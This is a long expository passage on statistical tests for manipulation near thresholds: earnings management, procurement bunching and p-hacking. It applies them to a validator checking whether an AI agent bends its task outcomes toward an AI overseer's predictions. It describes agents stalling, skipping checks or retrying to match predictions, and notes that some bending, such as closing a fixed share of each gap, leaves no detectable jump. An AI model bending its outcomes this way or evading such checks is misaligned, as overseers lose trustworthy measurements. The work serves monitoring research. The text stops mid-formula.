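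*The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* (2014) instead compares two earnings figures for the same company and year. When an accounting standard changes, a company may have to report an old year's earnings again under the new rules, but managers were working toward only the original figure. The comparison gives evidence of several irregularities in the original figures, including too few one-cent decreases and too few profits ending in nine cents. Since each pair comes from one company in one year, neither scaling nor selection is a plausible explanation.

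An AI overseer's errors can have the same scaling problem if the validator normalises them. Suppose the overseer predicts a test score of 80 out of 100, and the validator divides any gain over the prediction by the 20 points still available and any shortfall by the 80 points predicted. A score of 82 becomes +10%, while a score of 78 becomes −2.5%. If the raw scores are spread evenly around 80, the normalised errors are four times as dense just below zero as just above it. The validator would see a large jump that the agent did not cause. Testing the raw errors first, grouped by the size of the prediction, avoids this.

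### Missing companies and discarded runs

A jump can also appear because some cases never entered the data. A researcher who studies only companies that analysts follow may leave out more loss-making companies than profitable ones. Stock exchanges also prefer to list profitable companies. Dechow and colleagues found preliminary evidence that such selection accounts for part of the jump at zero.

Missing companies are unlikely to account for all of the jumps. Burgstahler and Chuk cite three studies that compared closely related measures of earnings with the same scaling and selection. The jumps appeared in measures that managers had a reason to adjust, but not in those they had little or no reason to adjust. If missing companies had caused the jumps, they should have appeared in both kinds of measure.

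For an AI overseer, the missing cases are discarded runs. Suppose an agent ignores the overseer's predictions, and 100 runs would end in each minute on either side of the predicted time. The software that collects the results marks 40% of the late runs as failures and deletes them. The first row below shows the resulting log. The second row shows the log if the agent instead speeds up 40 runs that would have been a minute late.

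| Error in minutes | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of late runs deleted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent speeds up near misses | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Both logs have a jump at the same place, but deleting late runs creates no bunch. If the software deletes them at a steady rate, it also lowers the counts at every distance beyond the threshold, so the counts farther out help to distinguish the two logs. If it mostly deletes runs that are slightly late, the lack of a bunch is the only clue. It is safer to keep a record of every run that started, including those that crashed or were restarted.

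### Searching the accounts for the adjustments

If managers turn small losses into small profits, accruals are the obvious place to look for evidence, because they depend on managers' estimates. Dechow and colleagues modeled the accruals a company would normally have, given its sales, property and equipment, accruals the year before and growth in the following year. They called the unexplained part "discretionary", meaning that managers might have chosen it. If managers used accruals to avoid reporting losses, companies with small profits should have higher discretionary accruals than companies with small losses.

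They did not. Both groups had high discretionary accruals compared with other companies, and about the same share of each group had positive ones. The jump also did not shrink when Dechow and colleagues kept only companies whose discretionary accruals had lowered their earnings.

The tests could not establish whether the accruals were free of manipulation or the accruals model was too weak to detect it. The model passed some checks. For example, it tended to estimate high discretionary accruals for companies in years when the US Securities and Exchange Commission said they had overstated their earnings. But it explained only about 20% of the variation in accruals, so it could easily miss an adjustment worth a cent a share. The uncertainty in Degeorge and colleagues' model may also explain why companies with small losses had high accruals, if some of them tried to reach a profit and fell short.

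Managers can also change the business itself, such as by cutting prices to boost sales late in the year or by postponing maintenance. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found signs of such measures among companies reporting small annual profits, and some evidence of them among companies that met or beat analysts' annual forecasts. After several checks, Roychowdhury judged that a desire to avoid reporting a loss explained these measures better than a sensible response to business conditions did.

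Dechow and colleagues mention that a clear goal, such as making a profit, may simply motivate employees to work harder. That would be a reason not to accuse managers of manipulating the accounts, but the extra effort would still count as bending if the goal were an overseer's prediction, because bending doesn't depend on motive. A validator therefore doesn't have to settle the question of honesty that has divided accountants. Finding no trace of one method is weak evidence that an agent did nothing to bend the outcome, because an agent that never sits idle to fill the predicted time may still skip checks to avoid exceeding it.

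### What happened after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act?

In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It created a board to oversee auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and required companies to report on their internal controls. If managers were causing the jumps, these stricter rules should have made the jumps smaller.

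*Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) reported that the jump at zero vanished soon after the Act and had not come back. Burgstahler and Chuk consider this strong evidence against the scaling and selection explanations. Researchers were still scaling earnings and selecting companies in the same ways after 2002, and Gilliam and colleagues found no change in the data that would explain why the jump disappeared if those methods had caused it.

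That result concerned annual earnings, which auditors must check. US companies may publish quarterly earnings without an audit, so managers have more freedom with them. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) compares the two, using 222,611 annual and 829,664 quarterly results from 1980 to 2020. As in the earlier result, the annual jump disappeared after the Act. The quarterly jumps shrank but remained, based on the Burgstahler–Dichev statistics.

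| Quarterly results | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −32.88 | −9.73 |
| Small profits | +28.44 | +11.09 |
| Small decreases from a year earlier | −13.83 | −2.78 |
| Small increases from a year earlier | +19.96 | +7.27 |

The quarterly statistics were roughly twice as large as the annual ones even before the Act. That difference alone is weak evidence about managers' freedom, because four times as many reports would double the statistic even if managers adjusted the same share of them. The researchers corrected for this and still found that the quarterly jump at zero had declined less than the annual one.

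This fits the idea that audits restrain managers, and scaling doesn't easily explain a jump in unaudited figures but not in audited ones. Still, the Act may not have been the cause. The quarterly jump at zero lasted until 2013 and then largely disappeared, and the researchers don't know why. Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the jump in Europe persisted after the European Union introduced similar rules in 2006. The European rules may have been less effective, or something else may have removed the American jump.

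There are other possible explanations. Kerstein and Rai (2018), in *Reexamination of earnings management before and after SOX*, point to two earlier accounting bulletins from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, examine the dot-com boom, when many companies with high market values and no revenue went public. Dividing a large loss by a very high market value gives a small scaled loss, so these companies could fill the gap below zero without anyone changing how they reported earnings.

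The jump at analysts' forecasts persisted after the Act in both annual and quarterly data, although the other jumps disappeared. Either managers kept managing earnings to meet forecasts after they had stopped doing so to avoid losses, or this jump has a cause that stricter auditing doesn't affect, such as the analysts' behaviour.

### Forecasters who aim slightly low

Analysts depend on managers for information, and managers like to beat forecasts by a small amount. An analyst can please them by publishing a forecast slightly below the earnings the analyst expects. The company can then beat the forecast by a cent without anyone adjusting the accounts.

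Lowering a forecast so that the company can beat it works best when the analyst has precise information. Suppose an analyst expects two companies to earn 20 cents a share. The first could earn anything from 18 to 22 cents and the second anything from 0 to 40, with every value in the range equally likely. If the analyst forecasts 19 cents for both, the first company has a 75% chance of beating the forecast, but the second has only a 52.5% chance. To give the second company a 75% chance, the analyst would have to forecast 10 cents, which would usually be much less accurate than the 19-cent forecast for the first.

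If analysts shade their forecasts this way, small beats should be more common where forecasts are precise. A study tested this on 118,730 quarterly results from US companies between 1993 and 2013. It measured precision by how closely analysts agreed, using the standard deviation of their latest forecasts for companies with at least three analysts.

Of the results that differed from the consensus by 1 or 2 cents, 67.5% were above it (small beats) and the rest were below it (small misses). The standard deviation of analysts' forecasts averaged 1.87 cents for small beats and 2.75 cents for small misses. When the researchers sorted the results into ten groups by how much analysts disagreed, small beats became steadily less common relative to small misses as disagreement grew. In the two groups with the most disagreement, small misses outnumbered small beats.

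The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for company size, growth, recent news and other characteristics. Moving from fairly high disagreement (the 75th percentile) to fairly low (the 25th) raised the probability of a small beat rather than a small miss by 28.7%. It also raised the probability that earnings would match the forecast or exceed it by 1 cent, from 14.0% to 34.6%. This second result is less informative, because precise forecasts have smaller errors in both directions even when nobody skews them.

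Managers might have caused the pattern instead. Perhaps they try harder to meet a forecast when analysts agree, or find it easier to aim at. The researchers looked for signs of this in several ways:

- They identified quarters in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had found materially overstated earnings. Small beats were not significantly more common, relative to small misses, in these quarters than in other quarters, and the link with disagreement was not significantly stronger in them.
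- They separated quarters in which the company had given public guidance from those in which it had not. The link was stronger with guidance but remained strong without it.
- They measured how much the consensus had moved around before the announcement, since a steady target is easier to hit. This did not explain the link.
- They replaced disagreement with the analysts' past accuracy on other companies, which the company's own managers can hardly influence. Small beats were again more common when the analysts were better.

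These results cast doubt on many researchers' practice of treating a company that just meets or beats its forecast as a suspected manipulator. The study examined three conditions that should make manipulation harder: a balance sheet already inflated by past adjustments, the audited fourth quarter, and analysts' cash-flow forecasts. In seven comparisons, small beats or exact matches were significantly less common under these conditions, as one would expect if managers were responsible. But earnings are also harder to forecast under all three conditions, and once the researchers controlled for disagreement, five of the seven differences were no longer significant.

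Nobody observed what the analysts privately expected, so the evidence for shading is indirect. A company that smooths its earnings would be easier to forecast and might also be good at landing just above the forecast. Shading also can't explain the jumps at zero profit or at the previous year's earnings, which don't depend on a forecast. And it doesn't explain the shift in earnings that Shore found when brokerage mergers changed the consensus. Most likely, both managers and analysts contribute to the jump at the forecast.

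An AI overseer could learn to bias its predictions without trying to please anyone. If developers penalise it more when a task overruns than when a task finishes early, it will learn to predict times that are slightly too long. The next table shows the expected errors on 1,000 tasks, rounded to whole minutes, when the agent ignores the predictions. Both overseers' errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 minute for the skilled overseer and 10 minutes for the weak one.

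| Error in minutes | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, predicts its best estimate | 0 | 6 | 61 | 242 | 383 | 242 | 61 |
| Skilled, adds 1 minute | 6 | 61 | 242 | 383 | 242 | 61 | 6 |
| Weak, adds 1 minute | 38 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 39 | 38 |

In the second row, 61 tasks are a minute late, compared with an average of 124 in the two neighbouring bins. The Burgstahler–Dichev statistic for that bin is about −5.8, even with Lahr's correction. A validator who took this dip as proof of bending would reject the overseer because it was skilled. The weak overseer adds the same minute but produces no dip.

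Shading moves the whole distribution sideways without creating a jump in it, but the steep side of a narrow peak looks like a jump when the bins are as wide as the peak. Finer measurement therefore helps. In a log kept in seconds, the distribution of the skilled overseer's errors would be smooth through zero, and a density test with a narrow enough bandwidth should find no jump. An agent that watches the clock and stops just before the predicted time runs out would leave a sharp break even in seconds. The median error is another clue, since shading moves it away from zero, but an agent that finishes early to be safe would move it too.

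### Does the jump follow the threshold when it moves?

Limits and round numbers can also produce misleading bunches. Dechow and colleagues note that some financial assets can earn little but can't lose money, which would make small profits more common than small losses. An AI agent's error count likewise can't fall below zero, so if an overseer predicts zero errors, every outcome will either match the prediction or exceed it. If the testing software stops every run at 30 minutes, many runs will end at that limit. When the overseer also tends to predict 30 minutes, the forecast errors for these runs will bunch at zero.

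If an agent creates a bunch in response to a threshold, the bunch should move when the threshold moves. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, used this to study public purchasing in Colombia. A public body there can use a quick procedure with few formalities if the estimated value of a purchase is below a legal threshold. It must hold an open tender for many purchases above a second threshold, which is ten times as high. Officials can therefore avoid a stricter procedure by keeping the estimate low.

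The thresholds are multiples of the monthly minimum wage, and the multiple depends on which of five budget bands the body is in. The government resets the minimum wage every January, so the thresholds in pesos, unlike round numbers, change each year, by between 3.5% and 23%. For bodies in the lowest band, the small-purchase threshold was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimated 49,631 excess purchases just below the small-purchase threshold, or 86% of purchases in the last 5% before it, and 3,157 just below the tender threshold, or 63%. They then repeated the calculation with the thresholds in the wrong places. The table gives the excess as a multiple of the number of purchases expected in one bin, which is 1% of the threshold wide.

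| Position of the threshold in the calculation | Small purchases | Tenders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30.8 | 8.4 |
| Using the previous year's minimum wage | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Using the next year's minimum wage | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Average at thresholds for other budget bands | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The excess appears only at the threshold that applied to that body in that year, and it barely changes when Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño drop every estimate that is a whole number of millions of pesos. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure on both sides of the tender threshold, show no excess there. Some other purchases that the thresholds don't cover show a small excess, mostly at the exact value of the threshold, perhaps because officials use the legal figure as a convenient budget. The researchers estimate that such habits account for at most about a tenth of the main result.

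As a further check, the researchers used larger public bodies, whose own thresholds are much higher, to estimate how many purchases smaller bodies would have made at each value. This estimate already accounts for the popularity of round numbers, and it gave an excess of similar size. The comparison also showed that moving a threshold can't reveal everything about the purchases that bunch below it. If officials had only trimmed purchases that were slightly above the threshold, about as many should be missing above it as were added below. For small purchases, the shortage between the threshold and one and a half times its value was only 31% of the excess. The rest of the excess may have come from larger purchases that officials split up, though the researchers found little sign of that, or from purchases that would otherwise have used a different procedure.

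Later changes to the contracts are better evidence of intent. Colombian law allows officials to enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. An estimated 46.2% of the contracts bunched below the tender threshold ended up above it.

An overseer's predictions already vary from task to task, which makes part of this check easy. If outcomes bunch at a forecast error of zero whether the prediction is 22, 30 or 41 minutes, a fixed 30-minute limit can't be the reason. But the Colombian thresholds move for a reason unrelated to any particular purchase, whereas a good overseer predicts a longer time because the task is longer. A skilled overseer that shades its predictions would also produce a false jump that follows the prediction from task to task.

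The agent and the overseer may also be responding to the same target. Burgstahler and Eames (2003), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, found that analysts anticipate that companies will manage earnings to avoid small losses and small earnings decreases. A company can therefore match its forecast while aiming only to avoid a loss. Similarly, an overseer that knows about a client's one-hour deadline may predict that a task will take 60 minutes, and the agent may finish in 60 minutes because of the deadline, without having seen the prediction.

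To separate these cases, the validator has to move the threshold without changing the tasks or the predictions. Suppose an agent gets credit for finishing within the predicted time, and the developers then tell the agent, but not the overseer, that it will get credit for finishing up to 10% over. If the agent was adjusting near misses to meet the threshold and earn credit, the jump should move from 30 to 33 minutes on tasks predicted to take 30 minutes, and from 60 to 66 on tasks predicted to take 60. If shading, a time limit or the client's deadline caused the jump, it should stay where it was. That wouldn't clear the agent, though, because an agent that treats the prediction as a sensible budget may keep aiming for 30 minutes whatever the credit rules are.

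## When does bending leave no jump?

A validator who finds no jump in an overseer's forecast errors may have too few tasks to detect one, in which case collecting more will help. But some kinds of bending leave no jump however long the log is. So if a density test on a long log shows no jump, that is good evidence against the kinds of bending that would leave one, but almost no evidence against the rest.

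### Too few moved cases

In the example that introduced the Burgstahler–Dichev statistic, 40 of 1,000 cases moved from just below the threshold to just above it, and the statistic was −5.9. Suppose only 5 cases move, and each bin near the threshold would otherwise hold 100. The bin just below the threshold now holds 95, and its neighbours hold 100 and 105. The neighbours average 102.5, so the bin is 7.5 short, and

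s² = 1,000 × 0.095 × 0.905 + ¼ × 1,000 × 0.205 × 0.795 = 126.7.

That makes s about 11.3 and the statistic about −0.67. If no outcomes had been bent, the statistic would be at least that far from zero about half the time.

More data solves this problem. If the proportions stay the same, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of cases, while s grows only with the square root of that number. The expected statistic reaches −1.96 when the log is (1.96/0.67)² times as long, which is roughly 9,000 cases, or 10,000 with the term that Lahr adds to s². Even then, the validator has only about an even chance of a significant result, because the statistic falls short of its expected value half the time. An 80% chance requires about 18,000 cases.

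| Cases moved per 1,000 | Expected statistic with 1,000 cases | Cases needed for an expected −1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.78 | 500 |
| 10 | −1.35 | 2,100 |
| 5 | −0.67 | 8,700 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 221,000 |

Halving the share of moved cases roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A coding agent might complete 9,000 tasks in a reasonable time, but probably not 221,000.

Sometimes the validator can do better by discarding data. Suppose the 5 moved cases all come from the one task in eight that carries a bonus for finishing on time. If the validator tests those 125 tasks alone, the shortfall is still 7.5, but s falls to about 3.6 because the other 875 tasks added only noise, and the statistic is −2.1. As with bin width, though, the validator has to choose the group before looking at the errors.

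### Imprecise control

An agent can also bend many outcomes without creating a jump. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) points out that when people try to change their scores but can't do so precisely, the distribution of scores stays continuous. About as many of them then land just above the threshold as just below it, by chance.

For example, suppose an agent estimates partway through each task when it will finish. For every minute before and after the overseer's predicted time, there are 100 tasks with estimates in that minute. When the agent expects to be up to 4 minutes late, it speeds up and aims to finish 1 minute early. Chance then shifts every finishing time, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

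| Minutes late | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 154 | 138 | 104 | 70 | 51 | 51 |

The agent has bent many outcomes, but the counts fall steadily across the threshold. The Burgstahler–Dichev statistic for the first late minute is zero because that minute's count, 104, is the average of the counts on either side, 138 and 70. It would still be zero with ten times as many tasks. If the validator knew that the honest counts were all 100, it could detect the bending from the hump. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell whether the hump came from bending or from an overseer that tends to predict slightly too long.

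More data also doesn't help when jumps in opposite directions cancel. Ishihara and Sawada show that McCrary's density test can't confirm that harmful manipulation is absent unless the researcher adds an assumption. It is enough to assume that manipulation goes in only one direction. This assumption also rules out precise responses to a hidden threshold near the known one, such as a deadline that the agent knows about and the validator doesn't. The assumption is reasonable for an agent whose only incentive is to finish on time, but not for one that tries to match the predicted number from both sides.

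### Searching for the best result

Research on p-hacking gives a better idea of how often tests miss manipulation. P-hacking means trying different analyses of the same question until the p-value looks good. Tests for it check a large collection of published p-values for irregularities, much as the earnings tests check profits.

*Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) shows that, without p-hacking, the density of p-values from most common tests is continuous and never rises as p increases, whatever mix of effects the researchers are studying. For t-tests, the density also has an upper bound at each value of p.

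Suppose a researcher runs two independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist and reports the smaller p-value. The density of the reported p-value is 2(1 − p), which falls in a straight line from 2 to 0, with no jump at 0.05 and no hump below it. The only sign of the selection is that this density exceeds the upper limit for honestly reported p-values. With one-sided t-tests, that limit is about 1.15 at p = 0.3, and this researcher's density there is 1.4.

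Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, simulated two kinds of p-hacking. In a threshold search, the researcher keeps the first result if it is significant at the 5% level and otherwise tries alternatives. In a minimum search, the researcher tries all the alternatives and reports the smallest p-value. Each sample had 5,000 p-values, half from researchers who p-hacked. None of the effects was real.

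The table shows how often two of the tests detected a problem. One checks for a jump at 0.05, using the method of Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma. The other combines checks on the curve's shape with the ceilings. Both aim for a false alarm rate of 5%, so a figure near 5% means the test did no better than chance.

| What the researchers varied | Threshold search, jump test | Threshold search, combined test | Minimum search, jump test | Minimum search, combined test |
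|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 26.3% | 70.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Instrumental variables | 19.1% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| Number of time lags in the standard error | 15.2% | 22.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Grouping of data in the standard error | 24.4% | 21.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

The jump test missed most of the threshold searches too, even though half the researchers were p-hacking. A larger sample would help it detect threshold searches but not minimum searches, because minimum searches create no jump at 0.05.

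The search that is harder to detect is at least as harmful. In a simple version with two sets of control variables, Elliott and colleagues calculate that both searches produce false positives equally often, because each reports a significant result if either set gives one. The minimum search also exaggerates effect sizes more.

Something other than the search may also cause a jump. When the simulated journals published only a tenth of the insignificant results, the jump test found a problem in more than 90% of samples, including those with minimum searches. When the chance of publication fell smoothly as p rose, the test found a problem in about 5% of samples with minimum searches. Similarly, deleting late runs could put a jump in an overseer's log even if the agent's bending leaves none.

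### Selection with an honest explanation

Faridani (2026) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that no test can detect some p-hacking, because the reported results have exactly the distribution that honest researchers studying different effects would have produced. In other cases, a test fails because it checks for the wrong pattern, and a better test might succeed.

The proof uses t-statistics, which are estimated effects divided by their standard errors. An honest one is

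T = H + Z,

where H is the true effect, measured in standard errors, and Z is independent noise with a standard normal distribution. H can have any distribution, because nobody knows which effects researchers choose to study. Selective reporting is undetectable if it changes the distribution of T but the new distribution still equals H′ + Z for some other set of true effects H′.

Suppose the true effect, H, has a standard normal distribution across studies. Each researcher computes two t-statistics for the same effect, with independent noise Z₁ and Z₂, and reports the larger, which is H + max(Z₁, Z₂).

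Now imagine a second group of researchers who each compute one t-statistic and report it honestly. Their true effects are distributed like max(Z₁, Z₂), which was the noise in the first group, and their noise is standard normal, like the first group's true effects, H. Their statistics are the sum of the same two variables, so they have the same distribution. The reported statistics average 0.56 in both groups, but the true effects average zero in the first and 0.56 in the second. No test that uses only the reported statistics can tell the groups apart, even with a million of them.

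This can happen whenever the true effects contain an independent normal component with enough variance. Suppose a researcher reports the largest statistic from k tries, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. The noise in that statistic equals the average noise plus the gap between the largest noise term and the average. The average is normal with variance 1/k and independent of the gap. An honest explanation needs normal noise with variance 1, so the missing 1 − 1/k must come from the true effects. Their normal component therefore needs a variance of at least 0.5 for two tries and 0.875 for eight. If the tries have a correlation of ρ, the requirement falls to (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k).

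Selection can be detectable without leaving a jump. When every true effect is zero, the largest of eight statistics has a smooth curve with no jump, but its variance is only 0.37. Honest statistics always have a variance of at least 1, so the curve can't come from honest statistics.

### Why a threshold gives selection away

Selection is always detectable if the researcher tries again only when the first result misses a critical value. The researcher always keeps a first result just above that value, but keeps one just below it only if the second try is no better. This creates a jump in the curve at the critical value, which couldn't occur without selection because normal noise smooths the curve.

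The jump may still be very small. With independent tries and a one-sided critical value of 1.645, the density just above the critical value exceeds the density just below it by 3% if the true effect is zero, 18% if it is one standard error and 88% if it is two. The jump is small when there is no effect because a second try is usually worse than a near miss, so few near misses disappear. The same applies to an AI agent that retries a task after scoring below the prediction and submits the better score. If its second attempt seldom beats a near miss, the validator will need a very long log to detect the jump.

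Gradual rules leave no jump. Faridani describes an editor who publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that the true effect is positive. If the true effects have a standard normal distribution, the published statistics look exactly like honest reports from a field in which every effect is positive, even though a third of them come from negative effects. If the editor instead published everything above a fixed cutoff, there would be a jump at the cutoff.

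So a collection of t-statistics can't put an upper limit on how much selection has exaggerated the effects unless we assume what form the selection took. Faridani notes that Nikolay Kudrin has found a way to estimate a lower limit on the share of results affected. Rejecting the hypothesis of honesty is therefore informative, but failing to reject it gives little information about how bad the selection could be.

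### Small amounts of selection

Even detectable selection is hard to find if only a few researchers do it. With n statistics, chance moves the observed curve by an amount of order 1/√n. Suppose the share of p-hackers is also of that order, or around 1% for 10,000 statistics. If the true effects can take any value in some range, a slight change in their distribution can produce almost the same curve as p-hacking, with a difference smaller than the chance variation. Every test that uses only these statistics then has trivial power. If it controls its false alarm rate for all nearby honest curves, it rejects the p-hacked curve no more often than honest ones.

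This is consistent with the calculation of 9,000 cases. The Burgstahler–Dichev statistic can detect a share of moved cases of order 1/√n because it assumes that the honest counts lie on a straight line across three bins, which rules out honest curves that could look like moved cases. Without that assumption, a validator has to use narrower bins to look for smaller jumps, and detecting a jump half the size then takes more than four times as much data.

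Faridani proposes a test that measures the distance between the observed curve and the nearest one that could arise without selection. Given enough data, it will find any selection that is detectable at all. On 6,795 t-statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals, it found a significant distortion under all four ways of handling rounded numbers. The jump test gave a p-value of 0.04 on the numbers as printed, but 0.55 after Faridani undid the rounding by adding random amounts. On 17,680 outcomes from large medical trials, the new test found no significant distortion (p = 0.99).

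### From t-statistics to forecast errors

A log of forecast errors has an honest explanation if some overseer could have produced it with an agent that ignored the predictions. The t-statistics suggest when such an explanation exists. Part of each error is systematic, because the overseer misjudged the task, and this part corresponds to H. The rest is unpredictable run-to-run noise, which corresponds to Z.

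Suppose the unmanaged errors have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and repeated runs of the same task have times with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Assume that the overseer's misjudgments and the random variation between runs are both normally distributed. If the agent closes half of each gap between the predicted time and the time the task would otherwise take, the recorded errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. An overseer that never misjudged a task would get the same result without bending. The errors left by any weaker bending could also come from a more accurate overseer without bending, as the earlier comparison of two overseers with the same log implies. If the agent closes 60% of each gap, the standard deviation falls to 2.4 minutes. No overseer could achieve that without bending, because it would have to predict random delays before they happened.

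The analogy depends on the validator knowing how large the noise is. Statistical theory fixes the noise in a t-statistic at a variance of 1, but no theory gives the run-to-run variation of a coding agent, so someone has to measure it. Without that measurement, even a jump doesn't strictly rule out honesty, because the noise might not be smooth. Cerqueti and Ventura consider the assumption of continuity hard to defend in most applications.

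The validator also has an advantage over someone looking for p-hacking. P-hacking often inflates test statistics. If researchers test only nonexistent effects and report standard errors half as large as they should be, they find significant effects 33% of the time instead of 5%. Their statistics look exactly like honest ones from a field with many real effects, because honest t-statistics have a minimum variance but no maximum. Bending outcomes toward a prediction shrinks the errors, so strong enough bending pushes their variance below the minimum for honest errors.

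An agent that makes two attempts and submits the one closer to the prediction is bending its outcome. Always submitting the better one isn't bending, because the agent would do that whatever the overseer predicted, so reporting the larger of two results also isn't quite the right comparison. Suppose an agent's test scores are independent across attempts and normally distributed, centred on the predicted score with a standard deviation of 6 points. Submitting the closer of two attempts reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 3.6 points. The density of errors at zero doubles, and the curve has a sharp corner there but no jump.

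An agent may also have much more control than a p-hacker. Researchers who don't fabricate data can report only the p-values their analyses produce, whereas an agent that can delay submitting its work can choose almost any later finishing time. This control makes exact matches more likely, and a validator can count those. But it also lets the agent close a fixed share of every gap, which leaves no jump.

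### How smooth is an honest distribution?

It isn't enough to assume that honest outcomes have a smooth distribution without specifying how smooth. Bertanha and Moreira (2016) prove this for bunching tests in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*. They compare two sets of distributions. In one, the probability varies smoothly and no single value has positive probability. In the other, outcomes land exactly on a known value with positive probability. A test's size is its highest false alarm rate over the distributions in the first set, and its power is the chance that it detects bunching when there is some.

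Suppose an agent finishes a tenth of its tasks at exactly the predicted time. Replacing that spike with a smooth hump a millionth of a second wide gives a distribution in the honest set, because the definition doesn't limit how narrow a hump can be. The proof concerns continuous tests, whose results practically never change when the data change by a tiny amount. If such a test detects the spike 80% of the time, it also raises a false alarm on the hump about 80% of the time. Its power therefore can't exceed its size, even with an enormous log.

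This result doesn't apply to a test that counts exact matches, because moving an outcome by a billionth of a second can change the count. If honest times are continuous, they never match a prediction exactly, so a single exact match proves bunching. The false alarm rate is zero, and the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, where δ is the probability of an exact match on each task and n is the number of tasks. With δ = 1% and 300 tasks, that chance is 95%. But the test fails if the times are rounded.

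Counting exact matches doesn't help with a jump in a density. A steep but continuous drop can replace the jump and affect so few cases that the two logs would almost certainly be identical, so the argument applies to every test, continuous or not. Bertanha and Moreira prove a similar result for jumps in averages, such as a jump in students' later scores at the cutoff for summer school. They show that continuous tests for these jumps have no power above their size, and they credit Kamat with a proof based on a stricter measure of how similar two distributions are.

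The remedy is to assume a limit on how quickly the honest curve can change. For jumps in averages, Bertanha and Moreira show that their argument fails if the slope on either side of the threshold can't exceed a fixed number. Kamat shows that the usual tests have the right false alarm rate in large samples, given limits on the first three derivatives and on how variable the outcomes are. Researchers can sometimes justify a limit from what they know about the subject. In the summer school example, it seems reasonable to assume that one extra point on today's reading test goes with an average of less than one extra point on a later test.

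For a validator, the corresponding limit is how much the number of tasks finishing can change from one minute to the next without bending. Suppose 140 tasks finish in the last minute before the predicted time and 60 in the first minute after it. The difference is 80, with a standard error of about 14. If the counts could differ by at most 10 without bending, the remaining 70 is about five standard errors. If they could differ by 50, the remaining 30 is only about two standard errors, and if they could differ by 80, the whole difference could have arisen without bending.

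Bertanha and Moreira used simulations based on US House elections to test what happens when researchers get the limit wrong. They drew samples of 500 cases and ran a standard test for a jump in averages, set to a 5% false alarm rate for a gentle curve. When the true curve was continuous but very steep at the threshold, the false alarm rate rose to as much as 24%. The test lost most of its power when they made it strict enough to allow for steep curves. For the largest jump they tried, allowing even a moderately steep curve cut the detection rate from 28% to 12%.

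The limit can't be the same for every overseer. If a weak overseer makes 1,000 honest errors that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the counts in neighbouring minutes differ by at most about 7. For a skilled overseer with a standard deviation of 1 minute, they can differ by about 200. A limit loose enough for the skilled overseer could therefore miss a large jump in the weak one's log, while a limit set for the weak overseer would wrongly flag the skilled one's accuracy as bending.

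## What other traces does bending leave in the records?

An agent that closes half of every gap between its natural finishing time and the prediction leaves no jump for a density test to find. But it still has to change how it works from task to task, perhaps by adding checks to a short one and skipping them on a long one, and the records may show this. A validator can look for such traces without an experiment, but this takes more data than a list of predictions and outcomes, and honest agents can leave most of the same traces.

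### Errors that are too small

Error compression means that forecast errors are smaller than the natural variability of the outcome would allow. A validator who knows the variance of the agent's work from before it was predicted can measure the compression directly, as in the comparison of two overseers with the same log. Without that history, the validator needs to compare tasks that should be harder to predict with tasks that should be easier. If the overseer's errors are equally small on both, something may be shrinking the errors on the harder tasks.

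Share prices allow a comparison like this because, other things being equal, forecast errors in cents should be larger for companies with high share prices. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share and analysts' forecasts are typically off by 4 cents. If it splits each share in two, earnings fall to 50 cents a share and the typical error to 2 cents, although the business hasn't changed.

In practice they are hardly larger. Cheong and Thomas (2014), in *Management of actual and forecast EPS*, sorted 184,227 quarterly results of US companies from 1993 to 2011 into ten groups by share price. They estimated the shocks to each company's cash flow, accruals and earnings as the change from the same quarter of the previous year. The table gives standard deviations in cents per share for three of the groups, followed by two measures of how closely accruals offset cash-flow shocks.

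| | Lowest prices | Seventh group | Highest prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share price | $4.53 | $29.94 | $64.88 |
| Cash-flow shocks | 44 | 64 | 81 |
| Accrual shocks | 54 | 68 | 83 |
| Earnings shocks | 37 | 35 | 43 |
| Forecast errors | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of cash flow and accruals, companies pooled | −0.73 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Average correlation within a company | −0.55 | −0.84 | −0.83 |

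Earnings are cash flow plus accruals, so the variance of earnings shocks is

Var(cash) + Var(accruals) + 2 × correlation × SD(cash) × SD(accruals).

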